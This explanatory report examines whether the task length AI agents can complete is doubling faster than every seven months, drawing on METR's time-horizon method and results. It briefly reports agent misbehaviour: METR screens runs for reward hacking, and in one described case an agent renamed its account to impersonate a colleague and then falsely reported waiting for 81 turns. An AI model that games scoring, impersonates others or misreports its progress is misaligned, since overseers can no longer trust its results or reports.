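# Is the length of task that AI agents can complete doubling faster than every seven months, and what evidence would settle it?

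## What does the seven-month figure measure, and how does it differ from how long an agent runs?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, so that it can work through a task in many steps. One common way to track agents' progress is to measure the length of the tasks they can complete, where length means the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a group that tests AI models, introduced this measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported that the length of task agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

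Later measurements gave shorter doubling times. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities that matter for AI research and development were also getting harder to measure. People disagree about why the doubling times were shorter. Seven months may have been too long an estimate from the start, progress may have sped up, or the newer tests may exaggerate the pace. Some of the disagreement is also about words, because "how long a task an agent can complete" sounds like "how long an agent can work", but they are different quantities.

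### Human time and the time horizon

METR first times paid professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt the tasks with generally the same instructions and tools as the agents. They have about five years of experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that one very slow attempt does not raise much. For 21 of the roughly 170 tasks in the 2025 paper, METR had no usable timing, so its researchers estimated one.

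These examples from Kwa and colleagues give an idea of the range:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script (a file of commands) from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples |
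| 8 hours | Rewrite parts of a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs on graphics chips, aiming for a thirtyfold speed-up |

The people METR times start each task without prior context. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, so someone who already knows the project might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour task". A task must also be a single, connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

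Next, METR runs each agent several times on every task, and a program scores the attempts. Agents succeed less often on tasks that take humans longer, and METR fits a curve to that decline. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. In March 2025, Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon, at 59 minutes.

A 50% success rate is not very reliable, so METR also reports an 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts success in four attempts out of five. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet that was about 15 minutes. For other models too, the 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that the two horizons grow at nearly the same rate, with the 50% horizon doubling every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213 days.

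The 50% is a success rate across tasks of similar length, some of which are much harder for a model than others. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The doubling time

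Doubling time here means the number of months in which the time horizon of the best models doubles. If the horizon is h0 on some starting date and the doubling time is D months, then after t months the horizon is

h(t) = h0 · 2^(t/D)

Setting t to 12 gives the yearly growth factor, 2^(12/D). After a year, the horizon is about 3.3 times as long if D is 7, and 8 times as long if D is 4. Halving D doubles the exponent, which squares the yearly growth factor, so with a doubling time of 3.5 months the horizon becomes almost 11 times as long in a year.

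Forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. Thirteen months later, at the end of 2026, the best horizon would be about 18 hours with a seven-month doubling time and about 48 hours with a four-month one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, weighed rates like these when she made a forecast for the end of 2026 that January. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised her median guess to 24 because recent growth might have been faster than the trend.

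By early March, Cotra thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. Taken at face value, that is a doubling in about two months. But the 95% confidence interval (the range of values compatible with the data) ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean almost no growth. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. Two models are far too few to establish a growth rate, which is why METR fits its trend to many.

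Kwa and colleagues based their March 2025 estimate on 13 frontier models (roughly, those among the most capable of their day) released between 2019 and 2025. They estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% interval of 171 to 249 days, or about 5.6 to 8.2 months. A four-month doubling time for the whole period falls well outside this interval. However, the interval reflects only chance variation in which tasks and attempts were sampled, not the possibility that the tasks were the wrong ones.

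Under this formula, the doubling time can be correct even when the horizons are wrong. Suppose METR's contractors take three times as long as an experienced insider on every task. Every horizon is then three times as long as it would be if the insider's times were used, which changes h0 but not D. If the error is larger for long tasks than for short ones, it distorts D as well.

### How long agents actually run

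In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) describes the time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an agent can replace with a 50% success rate. A five-hour time horizon therefore refers to work that would take a person five hours. Run length is the clock time an agent works without a person stepping in, and METR has had to correct people more than once for reading the time horizon that way.

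According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They often write code in one go where a person would build it up in stages, and they need to look up fewer things. An agent working at five times human speed would run for one hour on a task that takes a person five hours. METR does not publish the agents' exact times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and how the agent is set up.

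Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports some of the few published figures on how long agents run in ordinary use. The figures are for turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks the user a question, or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over a few months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

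The longest turns grew from 25 to 45 minutes in a little over three months, which implies a doubling time of about four months. This doesn't support the faster rate, because the median barely moved over the same months and the result depends on which turns one picks. The longest turns then got somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, though the models had not become less able. Anthropic suspects that the new users changed the mix of sessions, and that people back from the holidays moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space reports that turns lengthened again when Claude Opus 4.6 came out.

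The 99.9th percentile also rose smoothly across model releases, which is another reason to doubt that it tracks ability. If the growth came purely from better models, it should show a jump at each launch. Anthropic attributes the rise to a mixture of users learning to trust the tool, more ambitious tasks, and improvements to the product.

How much an agent does between check-ins also depends partly on the user. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, counted actions instead of minutes. Each prompt set off about 10 actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Typical novices got about five actions per prompt and experts about 12, and a gap remained after the researchers controlled for model family and kind of work. Both sets of turn figures come from interactive sessions, though, and Anthropic notes that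 non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity, so the longest unattended runs are probably missing.

Anthropic reported that its 99.9th percentile Claude Code turn lasted about 42 minutes, and cited METR's figure of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, but warned against comparing the two directly. METR tests agents with no human interaction and no real consequences, while Claude Code users interrupt the agent and it stops to ask them questions. Even without those differences, METR's figure measures how long tasks take a person, while Anthropic's measures how long the agent runs.

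### Why a longer run can mean less ability

Data from ordinary use are also a problem because the tasks keep changing, whereas a benchmark keeps them fixed. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks, ranging from science questions to automated research, and removed the time limits. With no instruction about time, the median run lasted 13 minutes for Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 10 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 6 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the tasks are short, so these figures are not upper limits on how long the agents can run, but they show that capable models in 2026 typically stop after minutes.

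In the main experiment, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added an instruction to each prompt telling the agent to work for a full stated period, from one minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra ended 63% of its runs within 5% of the requested time, GPT-5.6 Sol 39%, and Fable 5.1 only 4%. Increasing only the requested time sixteenfold made Astra run about 12 times longer on the same task, and Fable 1.9 times longer.

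Extra time usually did not improve the score. Between the shortest and longest requested times, the score stayed the same on nearly two thirds of the tasks and rose on about a quarter. In 74 of the 158 Astra runs with readable logs, the agent spent the last part of the run re-checking earlier work. In 14 others, it appeared to have finished and then issued a command that only waits. On one computer-use task, though, Fable scored 36% when the requested time was 15 minutes and 100% when it was an hour.

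An agent can also run for a long time because it is failing. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the number of steps a task requires from the number a run takes, and notes that repeated failures can turn twenty operations into eighty. It describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the next 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes, and the agent never obtained the code.

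Loops like this seem to have been more common in weaker models. Kwa and colleagues sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model, by what went wrong. Twelve of the GPT-4 failures came from repeating an action that had already failed, compared with two of the o1 failures. Half of o1's failures came from abandoning the task too early, possibly because the tasks it still failed were harder. So a more capable agent may run for less time because it no longer gets stuck, or because it gives up, and we can't tell which from running time alone. Running time also depends on how fast a model generates output. Anthropic offers a mode of Claude Opus 4.6 that generates output 2.5 times faster, which should shorten its runs without making it any better at the work.

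### Three claims in one dispute

Someone who says that seven months is out of date may mean that the time horizon was growing faster than that throughout 2019–2025, and that METR's tasks or methods hid it. If so, better measurements of the same models would give a steeper trend. METR's January 2026 rebuild of its task suite provides some evidence against this. METR (2026) reports that the doubling time for 2019–2025 was still 196 days, or a little under seven months. But METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it did not retest the early part of the trend.

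Or they may mean that doubling sped up around 2024. Seven months could then be a correct average of slower doubling in the early years and faster doubling later. Kwa and colleagues raised this possibility in March 2025. When they used only models from 2024, they got a doubling time of about three months, but they had too few models to trust it as a forecast.

METR's doubling times, both slow and fast, are estimates of growth in the length of tasks agents can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people. They bear on whether the old average was too slow and whether the rate rose around 2024. A separate claim is that the stretches agents actually work are lengthening faster, so people can leave them alone for longer. This may well be true, and it may matter more to an employer or a safety team than the time horizon. Finding a doubling time for run length would require timing successive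 models on the same tasks under the same instructions. Anthropic's series covers only a few months of one product, and its users and tasks changed during that period.

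## How is a doubling time calculated from task results?

METR calculates a doubling time in two steps. It first uses each agent's passes and failures to estimate a time horizon. It then plots the frontier models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. The first step doesn't use release dates, as the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The way METR estimates horizons therefore doesn't force them to grow exponentially.

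### The tasks

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the later version of METR's paper (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), combines three sets of tasks. The largest, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), has 97 tasks, from one minute to 30 hours long, in cybersecurity, machine learning, software engineering and general reasoning. RE-Bench adds seven open-ended problems in machine learning research, each eight hours long. In one, the agent receives a language model with scrambled word representations and has to recover as much of its performance as possible. The third set, Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), has 66 single-step tasks that take one to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password.

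METR wrote SWAA because its first trend estimate covered too short a period. Using only HCAST and RE-Bench, it had measured nine models from 2023 and 2024 and found a doubling time of about six months. Only two of the nine dated from 2023, and the error bars were very wide. Older models would have lengthened the record, but GPT-3 passed none of the HCAST tasks and GPT-3.5 passed about 1%. SWAA tasks take only a few seconds, so METR could go back to GPT-2, which passed 40% of them. METR wrote 71 of these tasks without running any model on them, then dropped the five that more than one person had failed.

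Most SWAA tasks take between two and 15 seconds and most HCAST tasks take more than four minutes, so a horizon of about a minute depends on very few tasks near that length.

METR has since expanded the suite to 228 tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (TH1.1), its January 2026 rebuild. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 older tasks and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors, or an agent could easily pass without doing the work. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31.

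### Timing people and running agents

METR times people, whom it calls baseliners, as they attempt the tasks. It records their screens and audio to catch cheating, and pays them bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. On HCAST and RE-Bench, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded.

METR calculates the geometric mean of n successful times by multiplying them together and taking the nth root. If three people finish in one, two and eight hours, the geometric mean is about 2.5 hours, while the ordinary average is 3.7. Kwa and colleagues found that the geometric mean predicted agents' success better than the ordinary average did. They dropped failed attempts because many had little to do with the difficulty of the task. For example, the payment scheme gave people a reason to guess or give up early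 and move on to tasks they were better at. Dropping the failures may make hard tasks look shorter than they are.

METR times the other two sets differently. Its own staff did the SWAA tasks in a purpose-built web app, because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds, too much for a task that takes two seconds. On RE-Bench, baseliners had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR sets the human time at eight hours and the pass mark at the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours.

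Nguyen and Fithian put the typical number of human attempts in TH1.1 at about four per task, and report that 29% of tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. That share is much larger for the longest tasks, since METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

To test AI agents, METR connects each model to a scaffold, the program that gives it tools and passes its commands to the computer. It adjusts this set-up on a small separate set of tasks before the real test. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times per task, and METR now launches six runs. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. On HCAST tasks with a continuous score, a run passes if it reaches the target that the baseliners were also given. METR then looks for reward hacking, getting a passing score by exploiting the scoring program. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious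 runs, and human reviewers decide whether to change the result.

### From passes and failures to a horizon

For each agent, METR fits this curve:

logit p = α − β · log2(t)

Here t is a task's human time and p is the agent's chance of success. Logit p is the logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero when success and failure are equally likely. Each agent has its own α and β. A higher α means the agent does better on tasks of every length, and a higher β means its success falls off faster as tasks get longer. Because human time enters as a logarithm, each doubling lowers the log odds by β, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten, though this is only roughly true of METR's tasks.

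The 50% horizon is the value of t at which logit p is zero. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives log2(t) = α/β, so

h = 2^(α/β)

For the 80% horizon, the odds of success are four to one and logit p is ln 4, or about 1.39. The same equation then gives a horizon of h · 2^(−1.39/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β.

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 0.6, which makes α about 3.5. These are illustrative numbers, but they reproduce the usual finding that the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon:

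| Human time | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 14% |

An agent with a one-hour horizon should still succeed in about one in seven attempts at tasks that take a person a working day.

METR finds α and β by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the observed results most probable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as a sum over tasks:

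Σ w · [S · ln p + (1 − S) · ln(1 − p)]

S is the share of the agent's runs on a task that passed, p is the curve's prediction for that task, and w is the task's weight. A confident wrong prediction lowers the total much more than an uncertain one. If the curve predicts a 99% chance of success and the agent fails every run, the task contributes ln 0.01, or −4.6. A prediction of 50% would have contributed only −0.7.

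METR weights the tasks because many belong to families of similar tasks. One HCAST family, for example, asks for crosswords of different sizes. An agent that can do one will probably manage the others, so METR learns much less from twenty such tasks than from twenty unrelated ones. Each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. A family of 16 then has a total weight of 4, compared with 16 if every task counted fully and 1 if the whole family counted as one task.

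Until 3 March 2026, METR's code also mistakenly subtracted a penalty for steep curves. The penalty made every curve a little too flat. Removing it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier models. METR published the original TH1.1 figures before this correction.

### From horizons to a doubling time

The trend uses only frontier models, meaning those that had the longest measured horizon when they came out. Kwa and colleagues tested 16 models and counted 12 as frontier. For TH1.1, METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models and counted 11 as frontier. Without this rule, the release of a small, cheap model could make the trend appear slower.

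The frontier includes only models that METR has tested. METR warns that its results are not a complete record of the most capable models and that it sometimes skips releases. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the TH1.1 tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the economics of coding agents that refits the trend, excludes models with measurements above 16 hours and attributes this rule to METR.

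Each model's date is the day its developer first announced it. OpenAI no longer offers the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest versions still available and plotted them at the original dates. GPT-2 cannot handle enough text to work in the scaffold, so METR assigned it a score of zero on all of HCAST and RE-Bench. That assumption seems safe because GPT-3, which is far more capable, scored zero on them when tested.

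METR then fits a line by ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared vertical distances between the points and the line:

log2(h) = a + s · (release date)

The slope s is the number of doublings per day, so the doubling time is 1/s days. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days (about 5.5 to 7.9 months). Their earlier figure, from 13 models, was 212 days, which is too close to the revised one for the difference to matter.

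A hand calculation gives a rough check on the result. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, from April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. The horizon grew 3,300-fold, which is 11.7 doublings in 2,253 days, or one every 193 days. The fitted doubling time is a little longer because o3 lies above the fitted line.

The same two models show why METR fits an exponential curve. If the horizon had grown by a fixed number of minutes each year between them, GPT-4's would have been more than an hour when it came out in March 2023. A constant doubling rate predicts about seven minutes, and METR's estimate with the original suite was 5.4 minutes.

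Across all 12 AI models, the exponential curve had an R² of at least 0.96, so release date accounted for at least 96% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that a linear curve and a hyperbolic curve, which accelerates until it reaches infinity on a particular date, both fitted poorly. They did not use curves with more parameters because these can easily overfit 12 points. A high R² over six years of growth is a weak test of whether the rate changed near the end. On the later TH1.1 data, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found four growth models that fit equally well.

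### The intervals

METR's confidence intervals come from a hierarchical bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the existing data. For each sample, Kwa and colleagues drew task families at random with replacement, so some could appear more than once and others not at all. They then drew tasks from each selected family, and runs from each selected task, in the same way. Finally, they recalculated the weights and refitted the curve. They did this 10,000 times, and the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

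Drawing individual runs from a single pool would make the intervals far too narrow, because runs of the same task are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent, an agent would pass all or fail all of its attempts at a task about 60% of the time. In METR's data, this happened 83% of the time. Six more runs of the same task therefore add little information compared with six new tasks from new families.

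The interval shows how much the estimate might have changed if METR had built its suite from a different draw of similar tasks. For an individual model, it often extends a factor of two in either direction, and METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty in its horizons. The interval is wider than necessary for comparing two models tested on the same tasks, because it allows for the tasks being different.

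The bootstrap leaves out other uncertainties. It treats each task's human time as exactly known and assumes the shape of the curve is correct. It also uses the same list of models every time, so it doesn't measure how much the trend depends on which models METR happened to test. *The Customer Is the Builder* instead resamples the models and keeps the tasks' contribution fixed.

Noise in the human times seems to matter less for the doubling time than for the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) carried that noise through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The intervals on individual horizons widened by 14%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

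### An example with two models

A trend needs at least two points. In the original TH1.1 figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes (interval 32 to 106), and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes (interval 170 to 729).

The ratio of the two horizons is 320/60, or 5.3, and log2(5.3) is 2.4. That makes 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. If the March 2026 correction took the full 20% off Opus 4.5's horizon and nothing off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, the doubling time would be 4.3 months.

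The intervals allow a much wider range of doubling times. If we take the low end for the earlier model and the high end for the later one, the horizon rose from 32 to 729 minutes, doubling every two months. With the opposite ends, it rose from 106 to 170 minutes, and the doubling time is 13 months. Read this way, the two models are compatible with a doubling time almost twice as long as the trend's seven months, or less than a third as long.

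But that range is too wide, partly because its endpoints assume the two estimates are at opposite extremes at once, which is unlikely even if their errors are unrelated. If the errors are independent and each interval is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the doubling time shrinks to about 2.4 to 8.5 months.

The errors are also related, because both models attempted the same tasks. Even among tasks that take humans the same time, models tend to do worse on the same ones. Kwa and colleagues measured how much better or worse each model did on each task than its horizon predicted, and found an average correlation of 0.40 between models. So if METR picked unusually easy tasks, both horizons would be too long, but any factor by which both are inflated cancels out of the doubling time. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon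 of any one model.

METR computes each model's interval separately, so the published intervals don't show how much of the error is shared between models. If the correlation between the two errors were 0.5, the range in this example would be about 2.7 to 6.2 months. The lower end would hardly change, but the range would no longer include seven months.

The cancelling is never complete because different models' horizons depend on tasks of different lengths. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon depends most on tasks of around an hour and Opus 4.5's on tasks of several hours, and METR could have picked easy tasks at one length and hard ones at the other. Something like this happened when METR changed its task suite. METR reports that its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make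 the trend line steeper, and the doubling time for models since 2023 became about a fifth shorter.

Even with perfect measurements, two models would be a poor basis for a trend, because so much depends on which two. These pairs all come from the same nine months and use the same TH1.1 figures:

| Pair | Months apart | Doublings | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.7 months |
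| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 2.9 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.0 | 2.4 | 3.7 months |
| o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 7.3 | 1.4 | 5.2 months |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 6.2 months |

A doubling time calculated from only two models depends on which two are chosen. Measuring from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 gives a strikingly short doubling time, while starting with GPT-5 gives one that supports the old trend. A line always passes exactly through two points, so the fit gives no sign that either choice is misleading. With a dozen models, readers can see how far individual releases fall above or below the line, and one unusually good model no longer decides the slope.

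The length of the period matters as much as the number of models. Suppose that models' results typically fall half a doubling above or below the true trend, independently of each other. Twelve models spread evenly over six years would then narrow a doubling time of 6.8 months to a range of about 6.3 to 7.4 months. If the same twelve were spread over only nine months, the rate would be eight times less certain, because half a doubling is large compared with the growth over so short a period. But the long record gives a more precise estimate of the current rate only if the rate stayed the same throughout, and a recent change in the rate can only be measured from the short record.

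## What have the measurements shown from March 2025 to November 2026?

METR has published doubling times from three versions of its task suite: TH1 in March 2025, TH1.1 in January 2026 and TH2 in November 2026. Its estimate for the whole period since 2019 has barely changed. Its estimates for recent models alone are shorter, some by more than half.

The first row below comes from Kwa and colleagues, the next six from METR's release of TH1.1, and the last from Kinniment and colleagues. The final column converts each doubling time into annual growth.

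| Published | Suite | Models covered | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | TH1 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days (7.0 months) | 171–249 days | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | TH1 | 2019–2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | 162–223 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | TH1.1, with TH1 figures for the oldest models | 2019–2025 | 196 days (6.4 months) | not given | 3.6 times |
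| January 2026 | TH1 | From 2023 | 165 days (5.4 months) | 129–211 days | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | From 2023 | 131 days (4.3 months) | 107–161 days | 6.9 times |
| January 2026 | TH1 | From 2024 | 109 days (3.6 months) | not given | 10 times |
| January 2026 | TH1.1 | From 2024 | 89 days (2.9 months) | not given | 17 times |
| November 2026 | TH2 | Recent frontier models | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | 2.1–4.9 months | 10 times |

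### March to December 2025

In the paper that gave the seven-month figure, Kwa and colleagues also raised the idea that growth had sped up in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the faster rate as a doubling every three to five months and calls it "pretty speculative" because only six data points supported it.

Six models released over about a year could not have settled whether task length was doubling faster than every seven months. Over 12 months, doubling every four months produces only 1.3 more doublings than doubling every seven, and METR's interval for a single model often extends a whole doubling above and below the estimate.

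METR tested more models over the rest of 2025. The table below lists those that set a new record on TH1, with horizons in minutes and 95% intervals in brackets. The last column has the figures METR published when it moved to TH1.1.

| Model | METR's result added | Horizon on TH1 | Horizon on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
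| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 109 (48–235) | not in the January release |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | not in the January release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

In January 2026, METR described the rate it had measured during 2025 as consistent with the historical trend. That is fair for the average since 2019, whose doubling time went from 212 days to 196 and stayed well inside the original interval. But nine months of new models change such a long average only slightly. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon on TH1 doubled every 3.8 months, almost the same rate as on TH1.1.

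Some people had expected even faster growth. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts). He suggested this might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August, but GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had involved no very large jumps and was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. He put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically.

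His doubling time of 185 days for 2024 seems hard to reconcile with METR's 109 days on TH1 for models from 2024 onwards, since METR's period covers the same year plus one of faster growth. Much of the gap probably comes from the trends' different starting dates. On the original suite, the horizon barely grew in the six months between the November 2023 version of GPT-4, at 8.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released in May 2024, at 9.2 minutes. A trend that uses only models released from 2024 onwards starts after most of that pause.

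A doubling time measured "from 2024" depends heavily on the starting date. Counting from the November 2023 GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling every 4.8 months, while counting from GPT-4o to the same model gives one every 3.7 months. Neither is a good estimate of the trend.

### The January 2026 rebuild

For TH1.1, METR re-estimated the horizons of fewer than half of the 33 models that had horizons on TH1. Some of the others were no longer available, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. The 196-day figure for TH1.1 still uses the TH1 horizons for the earliest models.

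For models since 2023 with results from both suites, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days on TH1 (interval 129 to 211) and 131 days on TH1.1 (interval 107 to 161). The TH1.1 estimate falls just inside the TH1 interval, but the TH1 estimate falls just outside the TH1.1 interval. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, which would change the measured trend even with the same models.

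*METR time horizons now 10x year* presents the new figures as confirmation that progress sped up in 2024. They are weaker evidence than an independent confirmation, because the two suites share most of their tasks and METR largely tested the same models on both. The 109-day figure from the old suite is better support, because it means that the faster rate Kwa and colleagues had noticed in a handful of models persisted after METR added 2025 models and before it changed any tasks. But METR gives no interval for either figure from 2024, so they deserve less weight than the ones from 2023.

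The larger suite also made the horizon estimates for the newest models more precise. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon on TH1 to 2.3 times on TH1.1.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the limit of TH1.1

That gain in precision lasted for about one model generation. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its results on 20 February 2026, with a horizon of about 14.5 hours. The correction of 3 March lowered this estimate to about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound was more than five times the estimate.

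*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks that a model can do and harder ones that it can't to estimate the model's ability. The hardest tasks in TH1.1 take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 could do some of them. According to Cotra, the data had 19 software engineering tasks with estimated human times above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably, and always failed the other five.

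With so few failures, a single task can change the estimate a lot. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the 14.5-hour estimate to something like eight or 20 hours. Those two figures are 1.3 doublings apart, or about five months of progress if task length doubles every four months. David Rein, also of METR, wrote: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of the previous few months was real or a statistical artifact.

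The bottom of the interval is more informative than the top. Opus 4.6 had completed long tasks, so there was good evidence that its horizon was at least several hours. The suite provided very little evidence about whether the horizon was closer to 12 hours or to 66.

In its 8 May update, METR added both an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and the warning about measurements above 16 hours. The timing suggests that Mythos Preview was near or past that limit. A measurement above 16 hours can still be evidence that horizons had become long, but its exact value is of little use for calculating a growth rate. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models with no published horizon. TH1.1 therefore gives a usable trend only up to about the start of 2026.

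### The November 2026 update

METR needed longer tasks to keep measuring the trend. The longest in TH2 take an estimated 200 hours, or five working weeks, compared with about 30 hours in TH1.1. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that TH2 also includes more open-ended work, and that models did worse where this work called for judgment.

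*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in TH2 are estimates. Cost is one likely reason. Lee reports that METR pays its baseliners at least $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 200-hour task would cost at least $10,000, and METR prefers several attempts. He also doubts that many experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to take part. So although TH2 can test models on much longer tasks than before, the lengths of those tasks are less certain.

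Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. They evaluated only publicly released models, and one of the most capable was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Faisal, citing the news site The Information, writes that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

In yearly terms, the interval runs from about fivefold to about 50-fold growth, with a central estimate of tenfold. That is a very wide range for a forecast, but even the slow end, a doubling time of 4.9 months, is faster than the 3.3-fold yearly growth that a seven-month doubling implies. That doubling time is also shorter than the 5.3-month lower bound of METR's TH1 estimate for 2019–2025. If both intervals are roughly right, recent growth has been faster than the long-run average.

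The case for a further acceleration during 2026 is much weaker. November's doubling time of 3.6 months is within the TH1.1 interval for models since 2023 (3.5 to 5.3 months). It matches the TH1 figure for models from 2024 and is longer than the TH1.1 figure for the same period, 2.9 months. So the November result looks more like a continuation of the rate METR had already measured for 2024 and 2025 than a new acceleration.

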